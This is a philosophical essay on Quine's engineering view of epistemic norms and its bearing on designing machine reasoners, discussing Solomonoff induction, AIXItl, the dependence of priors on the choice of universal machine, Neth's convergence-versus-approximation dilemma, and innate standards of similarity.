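| Prescriptive | Instructions about what to do | Yes |
| Hypothetical | Norms that depend on a goal | Yes |
| Categorical | Norms that hold whatever anyone's goals are | No |
| External well-motivated | Norms that serve goals worth having | Not by itself |
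| Internal well-motivated | Its own proof that those goals are worth having | No |

Wrenn uses brain imaging to show how science can provide norms that depend on a goal. Functional MRI measures blood flow, but neuroscientists use it to infer electrical activity. In 2001 researchers reported measuring both at once. Blood flow matched the signals arriving in an area of the brain and the processing within it, but not the signals leaving it. Neuroscientists can also use this finding about brains to judge when functional MRI is a good method.

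Engineering provides no examples of categorical norms. A good bridge for pedestrians may be a bad one for cars, and no bridge is good regardless of what people want from it. Quine seems to have held that epistemology does not need categorical norms. The only apparent reason Wrenn finds for this view in Quine's reply to White is that naturalized epistemology does not provide them.

The two objections about motivation concern whether the goal is worth pursuing. In Wrenn's example, people may get more out of heroin if they take it with friends, but that gives nobody a reason to take heroin. A naturalist could answer the external objection in the spirit of Quine's reply, by using science to show that true beliefs help people get other things they want. The internal objection would remain, because answering it requires epistemology to explain completely why truth is worth having. Wrenn claims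 only that Quine's comparison with engineering fails to refute the three remaining objections, not that they succeed.

These three objections are less troubling for someone designing a machine. The designer has already chosen a goal, and nobody expects a theory of induction to prove the goal worthwhile. What a powerful machine should aim at is a serious question for Friendly AI research, but it is separate from how the machine should learn.

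Wybo Houkes, a philosopher of technology, argued that the engineering reply conflicts with the rest of Quine's philosophy. Quine wanted strict science to do without intentionality, the property beliefs and purposes have of being about something. Houkes distinguished three programmes in Quine's naturalism and used an imaginary "Epistemic Skinner Box" to clarify the strongest. He then looked for ways technology could supply this programme with norms. Two conflicted with other parts of Quine's philosophy, above all the elimination of intentionality. A third would extend Quine's web of belief to include practical know-how. Houkes concluded that the technology of truth-seeking cannot supply the norms of Quine's strong naturalism.

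*Produced to Use* (Houkes and Vermaas, 2009) helps explain the conflict. It characterizes artefacts as objects embedded in "use plans". A thermometer, for example, would be an object that people plan to use for measuring temperature. A science without intentionality could describe the mercury and the glass but not the plan.

Wrenn has a partial answer to this. A hammer makes a bad wing for purely causal reasons, even if nobody ever tries to fly with one. Likewise, a device can predict badly whether or not anyone wants predictions from it. But a stone also predicts badly, and nobody considers it defective, because nobody built it to predict. What a thing was built to do is a fact about its builders' purposes. MIRI's researchers never tried to remove purposes from their vocabulary, so they can say what they want a machine to do and accept the engineering view of norms more easily than Quine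 could.

### The designer's standpoint and the machine's

When applied to machines, the engineering view has to cover both the people who design a reasoner and the reasoner itself. *How Norms In Technology Ought To Be Interpreted* draws a similar distinction between what engineers ought to do, such as design watches in certain ways, and what artefacts ought to do, such as keep time. Unlike a watch, a learning machine needs rules for reasoning, because it cannot learn without them.

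A designer works within existing science. Someone building a robot can use optics to choose a lens, statistics to handle noisy data and psychology to learn how people recognize objects. If the robot predicts badly, the designer can rebuild it. Quine's reply to White allows all of this.

When the machine first starts, it has only what its designer put into it. It needs a rule for changing its probabilities when its first data arrives, and it can't have learned that rule from data. Suppose psychologists find that people who have seen one red ball from an unfamiliar collection give a probability of 0.6 that the next will be red. Carnap's formula gives this answer with λ = 4, since (1 + 2)/(1 + 4) = 3/5. If the programmers stored this finding in the machine's memory, the machine would contain a true statement about people, but it would still need a rule for how that statement should affect its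 own probability of red. Adding a second finding, about how people use such statements, would leave it with the same problem.

The programmers could instead set λ to 4 in the machine. The machine's rule would then come from the description of human reasoning, but the programmers would have to judge that it suits the machine's task. If they know that every collection the machine will encounter is all one colour, the human rule is a poor choice. After one red ball, the next is certain to be red, so assigning that a probability of 0.6 rather than 1 lowers the machine's logarithmic score by 0.74 points.

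Johnsen's account of norms also has different consequences for describing reasoners and for designing them. He holds that people should follow the norms they do follow because they have no outside position from which to assess them. By the same principle, a machine should follow whatever rule its programmers installed. If that rule were Carnap's equal-description prior, which rules out learning from experience, a machine with no other rule could not find the fault in it, though its programmers could see it immediately.

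Programmers are still in Neurath's boat, since they judge the machine by their own science. But they can examine the machine's beliefs from outside and compare its prior with others before it has any data. Nobody was in that position with the people whose reasoning Quine wanted to study. His advice to improve a theory from within assumes that one already has a theory, so it can guide programmers but cannot give a new machine its first rule.

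### Ideals that nobody can build

Designers also need a method they can build, and no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction. Engineers compare methods that someone might use, so it is odd to call this one the best means of prediction. Hutter defined a computable version of AIXI, called AIXI*tl*, which considers only decision procedures of at most *l* bits that take at most *t* steps in each cycle. Its computing time per cycle is about *t* × 2^*l*, which exceeds 10^300 steps when *l* is 1,000. It is also longer than *l* bits, so, like AIXI, it is not among its own hypotheses.

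MIRI's *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* (2013) places Solomonoff induction partway through the process its title describes. Its example of the whole process is the study of causes. Philosophers argued for centuries about how people could learn what causes what. In the 1990s Judea Pearl and others showed mathematically that data can sometimes reveal causes without an experiment, and engineers then wrote software to do this in seconds. Solomonoff had turned the question of induction into mathematics, but by 2013 engineers had implemented approximations only for very limited uses. MIRI warned that people are much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics than mathematics into engineering, because they tend to leave something out. It thought people had left something out when they said that Solomonoff had solved the problem of induction.

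Bensinger relied on this sequence to defend the study of ideals. He argued that if Solomonoff induction would give perfect answers, people could use it as a standard for judging human and artificial reasoning, even though they could never run it. For example, it gives an exact sense in which a long meteorological account of lightning is simpler than "Thor did it". It might also explain why some practical methods work, if they share part of its structure. Bayesian updating already plays this role. Exact updating usually takes too much computation, but many good habits of reasoning resemble it.

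This defence also explains why Bensinger cared so much about flaws in an ideal that no one would build. If the ideal leaves the reasoner out of the world, closer approximations may reproduce the omission, as AIXI*tl* does. *MIRI's Approach* describes a way of choosing research problems that suits this concern, which is to ask what the institute would still be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler", for instance with plenty of computing power and very simple goals. More hardware alone would not solve a problem that remains under those conditions.

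An ideal can still be a poor guide to a practical method. With unlimited computing power, someone could sort a list by trying every possible order until one was right. For 20 names, that could mean checking more than two billion billion orders, whereas merge sort needs fewer than 100 comparisons. Trying every order shows what a sorted list is, but it doesn't suggest dividing the list in two, which makes merge sort fast.

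Solomonoff induction may have the same limitation, in which case it is mainly useful for making the goal exact. Quine's engineering view requires a stated goal, and he thought "truth or prediction" was enough. It is not enough for an embedded reasoner, which could predict its data very well by shutting itself in a dark room. Soares was still trying to state the goal that Quine took for granted when he looked for a better way to score such a reasoner.

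The contrast between description and prescription therefore mostly misrepresents Quine. He offered conditional norms of the kind engineers use, and prediction was one of the goals he named. But he offered them to people who already had a working method and a rough idea of what counts as predicting well. The designers of a naturalized reasoner have to supply the method and make that idea exact.

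## Where the starting assumptions come from

Designers have to give a machine its first rule for learning, whereas children are born with one. Quine tried to explain where the children's rule comes from and why it works. Solomonoff's theory gives designers a rule, which is to prefer short programs, but a program's length depends on the programming language, which the theory does not specify.

### Innate standards of similarity

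In *Natural Kinds* (1969), Quine argued that a standard of similarity is "in some sense innate". A child rewarded for responding to a red circle will later respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle, because the ellipse is more like the circle. Children cannot acquire all their standards of similarity this way, because learning from rewards requires them to already treat some things as more alike than others. Otherwise, Quine wrote in a passage that *How Quine Perceives Perceptual Similarity* (2020) quotes, a rewarded response would carry over "equally and indiscriminately" to every future episode.

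The essay also discusses a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and someone has already observed it, or it is blue and nobody has. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the first implies that the next emerald will be green and the second that it will be blue. In Quine's view, people expect green because green things are alike by their standards and grue things are not.

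Natural selection helps explain why these standards suit the world. Quine wrote that creatures "inveterately wrong in their inductions" tend to die before reproducing. A bird that avoids all red berries after one makes it ill will probably outlive a bird that instead avoids all food on that day of the week. Common ancestry also helps explain why people's standards match, which Quine needed for his account of how people learn a shared language.

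People can use what they learn to revise their innate standards of similarity. Quine described how these standards change and multiply as a person grows up, and how scientists eventually replace them with standards based on theory. For example, a marsupial mouse looks more like an ordinary mouse than like a kangaroo to an untrained person, but zoologists group it with the kangaroo.

In *Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds*, the AI pioneer John McCarthy (1987) applied Quine's essay to robots. Quine had discussed a puzzle about ravens. The sentence "all ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens". A green leaf is an instance of the second sentence, but it does not seem to support the first, as a black raven does. McCarthy suggested that AI researchers avoid the puzzle by copying babies, who presumably cannot formulate the second sentence. A robot could state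 its generalizations in a restricted language that cannot express it. McCarthy also thought that more is innate than Quine had claimed. Babies learn colour words late despite their parents' efforts, and they learn "apple" more easily than "yellow", so he thought the ability to pick out individual objects was probably innate too.

### What natural selection leaves unjustified

Natural selection explains why people's inductions have worked so far, but it does not show that they will go on working. Hypothetical ancestors whose standards of similarity were like "grue", but with the switch from green to blue due in 2100, would have made the same predictions as our real ancestors and left just as many descendants, so selection could not have favoured either group. Anyone who rules out the switch because nature has always been regular is already using induction. Biologists' evidence for natural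 selection also depends on induction.

Quine accepted this circle too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that even the claim that science is the best way to find out about the world must rest on science. He wanted to know why creatures like us predict better than chance, but left aside the question of why nature has any regularities at all.

Even as an explanation, natural selection accounts for only part of what people can predict. Some of our ancestors died from bad inductions about food and predators, but their survival did not depend on inductions about electrons. To explain our success with electrons, Quine pointed to scientists, who later revised their standards and must judge their methods by how well they predict.

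It is also unclear how much similarity depends on the world and how much on the creatures who judge it. *On Two Underappreciated Motifs of Quine's Naturalism* (Hubálek 2025) quotes a note in which Quine calls relative similarity objective, but then adds that "similarity is projected on the world from our associations". The encyclopedia article *Natural kind* quotes a more confident view, that it would be a miracle for scientists' predictions to succeed so often if their categories did not at least roughly match real kinds in nature. If that is right, some standards of similarity are closer to the truth than others, and designers could aim for those, though they would still have to learn from science which ones they are.

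### Whether innate standards fit empiricism

Innate standards refute empiricism if it means that the mind starts as a blank slate. Childers, Hvorecký and Majer (2021), in *Empiricism in the foundations of cognition*, argue only that Quine's innate apparatus weakens his empiricism. They begin with Quine's debate with the linguist Noam Chomsky, who imagined seating someone in front of a red chair and waiting for a remark. If the person says "red", the stimulus seems to have been the colour, but if the person says "It smells funny in here", it must have been the smell. The experimenter can therefore identify the stimulus only after hearing the response.

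Quine replied that he was concerned with how people respond when asked to accept or reject a sentence. Childers and colleagues answer that learning the relevant probabilities by counting would take far more data than any child gets, so children need something besides counting. Late in his career, Quine appealed to a "preestablished harmony" among people's standards of similarity, but Childers and colleagues consider this explanation neither satisfactory nor firmly empiricist. They see a parallel in deep learning, where engineers train many-layered networks on large amounts of data but must settle much of the design in advance. From the systems of the time, they concluded that machine learning would need hybrid models, broadly inspired by Immanuel Kant, to match human cognition. Kant held that the mind itself supplies the basic structure of experience.

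*Large Language Models and the Rationalist-Empiricist Debate* (King, 2024) calls this reading of empiricism "extremely idiosyncratic". Quine's "externalized" empiricism allows any innate apparatus that experiments can establish, and Quine described the behaviourist as "knowingly and cheerfully up to his neck in innate apparatus". Even Chomsky said that the dispute was over what kind of innate structure people have, not whether they have any. He thought the question was whether that structure amounts to general capacities for forming habits and making inductions, or to something more active and specific that produces knowledge of language.

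King is right about Quine, who said in "Natural Kinds" that innate standards are no objection to empiricism. The "preestablished harmony" is less mysterious than Childers and colleagues suggest, because Quine traced it to natural selection. Their doubt that standards of similarity are enough for learning a language is harder to dismiss, but Quine claimed only that such standards are necessary.

The dispute has limited bearing on AI. Buckner, in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, argues that the achievements of deep learning support a moderate empiricism. King objects that language models learn too differently from children to settle anything about people. He cites an estimate that a child hears about 10 million words or parts of words a year, while a language model trains on about 300 billion, which the child would need 30,000 years to hear. Newer models train on far more.

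Designers can choose built-in biases without deciding whether empiricists should approve of them. Many image-recognition networks, for example, are built on the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in a picture. Engineers can test whether this assumption improves a network's predictions. King similarly advises anyone who wants to model AI on human cognition to follow the best available science and stay out of the philosophical dispute.

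### Which programs are short

A Solomonoff reasoner also starts with a bias that comes from its universal computer. The length of a program depends on which operations are built into the computer, just as the length of a recipe depends on whether the cook already knows how to make pastry.

Suppose Law A and Law B are rival laws of physics. On one universal computer, A takes 20 bits to write and B takes 25, so A starts out 2⁵ = 32 times as probable as B. On another, which has part of B built in, A still takes 20 bits but B takes only 15, so B starts out 32 times as probable as A. Both machines can run every program, and Solomonoff's definition gives no reason to prefer either.

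Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, shows that this brings back Goodman's puzzle. Let 0 stand for a green emerald and 1 for a blue one, and suppose the first ten are green. In an ordinary programming language, a program that prints 0 forever is shorter than one that prints ten 0s and then switches to 1s. On what Neth calls a "gruesome" machine, the program with the switch is shorter. Solomonoff's theory therefore gives no reason to expect another green emerald until someone chooses the machine. That choice helps determine which patterns a Solomonoff reasoner expects to continue, as innate standards of similarity do for a child.

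Some preference for short programs is unavoidable. Probabilities sum to at most 1, so no more than 100 programs can each have a probability of 1% or more. Only finitely many programs can reach any lower threshold above zero, so all sufficiently long programs must be very improbable. But this holds for any prior over programs, including those of gruesome machines, and it doesn't determine how to rank any two particular laws.

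The usual reply to this problem is that data will eventually outweigh the choice of machine. Suppose that each new observation is twice as probable on Law A as on Law B. The odds on A then change as follows:

| Observations | First machine | Second machine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 to 1 | 1 to 32 |
| 5 | 1,024 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 15 | 1,048,576 to 1 | 1,024 to 1 |

The first machine's odds are always 1,024 times the second's, but after 15 observations both machines give A a probability above 99.9%.

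Neth derives the general result from a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. Let *p* and *p*′ be two priors that give every finite string of data some probability, and let *E*ₙ be the first *n* bits of the data. Suppose that *p*′ gives some probability to every event to which *p* gives some. Then, with *p*-probability 1,

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\;\sup_{H}\;\left|\,p(H \mid E_n) - p'(H \mid E_n)\,\right| = 0$$

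where *H* ranges over all the events to which the priors assign probabilities. Even the largest disagreement between them shrinks to zero. Any two Solomonoff priors meet the condition, once someone has rescaled them to obey the ordinary rules of probability. One universal computer can run another's programs if it has a translator. If the translator takes *c* bits, no string's weight falls by more than a factor of about 2^*c* in the move from one machine to the other, so it never falls to zero.

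This does not help a reasoner that has to act on little data. After ten green emeralds, the ordinary machine and the gruesome one can still disagree about the eleventh. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that for any short string and any continuation, someone can choose a universal machine that predicts that continuation.

### Neth's dilemma

No computer can calculate a Solomonoff prior, but its defenders usually reply that computers can approximate one. For example, a program could search for the shortest description of a string and stop after a fixed time. Solomonoff thought his theory could still serve as a "gold standard" for practical methods.

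Neth argues that defenders cannot rely on both convergence and approximation. An approximation that people can use has to be a computable prior. Hilary Putnam's argument against Carnap implies that for every computable prior, there is a computable sequence whose next bit the prior never gives a probability above 1/2. The prior therefore gives the first 20 bits of that sequence a probability of at most about one in a million, and the whole infinite sequence a probability of zero.

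Two approximations may have different blind spots, so the condition for convergence can fail. For example, Neth compares a prior that treats every bit as a fair coin toss with a prior that assigns probability 1 to an endless run of 0s. After a million 0s, the first still assigns probability 1/2 to the next bit being 0, while the second assigns probability 1. Neth also cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart. If *p* gives some probability to an event that *p*′ rules out, then *p* must also give some probability to the two priors moving toward maximal disagreement as they are updated on the same data.

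Nobody would use either of Neth's two priors to approximate Solomonoff's, but practical methods can also disagree permanently. Context tree weighting, which Rathmanner and Hutter recommend, efficiently combines all the predictors in a large class, each of which uses no more than a fixed number of preceding bits. Suppose the data repeat nine 0s followed by a 1. A version that uses up to nine bits learns to predict each 1 almost with certainty. A version limited to three bits can't do this, because 000 comes before most of the 0s as well as before each 1. It settles on a probability of about 1/7 for a 1 after three 0s, and more data do not change this.

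Designers could guarantee agreement by accepting only approximations that rule out the same events. But since every computable prior rules out some computable sequence, they would have to agree in advance on which patterns will never occur, the kind of assumption Solomonoff's prior was supposed to avoid. A defender could also say that the approximations are only tools for calculating, and that the reasoner's real probabilities are Solomonoff's. Neth grants that this would escape the dilemma, but doubts that a physical agent could have an uncomputable prior, since such an agent can represent and act on only what it can compute.

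Neth's argument removes the guarantee of agreement, but the approximations engineers build may still agree about the data they actually receive. Designers still have to defend which universal machine they approximate and how they approximate it, because they can't assume that enough data will make either choice irrelevant.

### Choosing a prior in the light of physics

Designers who know some physics could choose a machine on which the known laws have short descriptions. Rathmanner and Hutter describe two ways to give a Solomonoff reasoner background knowledge *y*, which they consider nearly equivalent in theory. The first supplies *y* to the universal computer as an extra input, so that a hypothesis counts as simple if it is short given *y*. The second places *y* before the data, as if the reasoner had already observed it. Rathmanner and Hutter also say that if *y* contained all scientific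 knowledge, the choice of machine would hardly affect predictions. That claim again relies on convergence, so by Neth's argument it holds for the uncomputable ideal but need not hold for a reasoner that someone can build.

Designers also have to avoid counting evidence twice. If they use experimental records to choose a machine's starting odds, they can't also give it those records as data at full weight. Suppose the records are 1,024 times as probable on Law B as on Law A. The first machine starts at 32 to 1 for A, and reading the records brings it to 32 to 1 for B. The second machine starts at 32 to 1 for B. If designers chose the second machine because of the records and then gave it the same records as data, its odds on B would rise to 32,768 to 1.

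Engineers could similarly set the complexity penalty for bridge hypotheses, which determined whether Cai preferred complicated laws or a complicated link between tiles and colours. They know roughly how complex a description of a lens, a light sensor and the wiring behind it needs to be, so they can reject a penalty that would make ordinary cameras wildly improbable. If they were unsure, they could include several penalties and give each a probability, but that mixture is itself a prior whose probabilities they would have to choose.

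Quine's naturalism permits this. He recognized no standpoint outside science from which to object to using physics to design a reasoner, and he approved of revising standards of similarity in light of theory. Leonard Savage, who wanted to build a robot with his own present beliefs, would not have objected either. Neth points out that the dilemma raises no new problem for people like Savage, who expect a prior to contain substantive assumptions about the world.

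If we choose the universal machine because it gives known physics a short description, the prior depends on the science it was supposed to support. That is a problem for anyone who wants a prior that needs no support from science. Rathmanner and Hutter write that initial beliefs should ideally come before any evidence, and must therefore rest on an "objective and universally acceptable principle". Their principle combines two old rules, to keep every theory that fits the data and to prefer the simplest.

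The literature on naturalized induction has a more practical aim. LessWrong defines the problem as finding an algorithm that predicts accurately and can treat itself as physical. The definition does not require a proof that the algorithm's starting point is correct. Bensinger wrote that any reasoner has to begin with some assumptions, perhaps provisional ones, and that what matters is whether it forms accurate beliefs and makes good decisions. This aim allows designers to use physics.

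Soares's demand that a reasoner cope with unfamiliar physics limits how designers may use current science. They can meet this demand in part by favouring known physics without ruling out the alternatives. If a machine starts with odds of 32 to 1 in favour of the wrong law, five observations that are each twice as probable under the right law will bring it to even odds, but it can never recover if it gives the right law a probability of zero. Any prior that designers can compute, however, will give zero probability to some computable sequences. They have to choose which sequences to exclude, and current science is their best guide to which ones the machine is unlikely to need.
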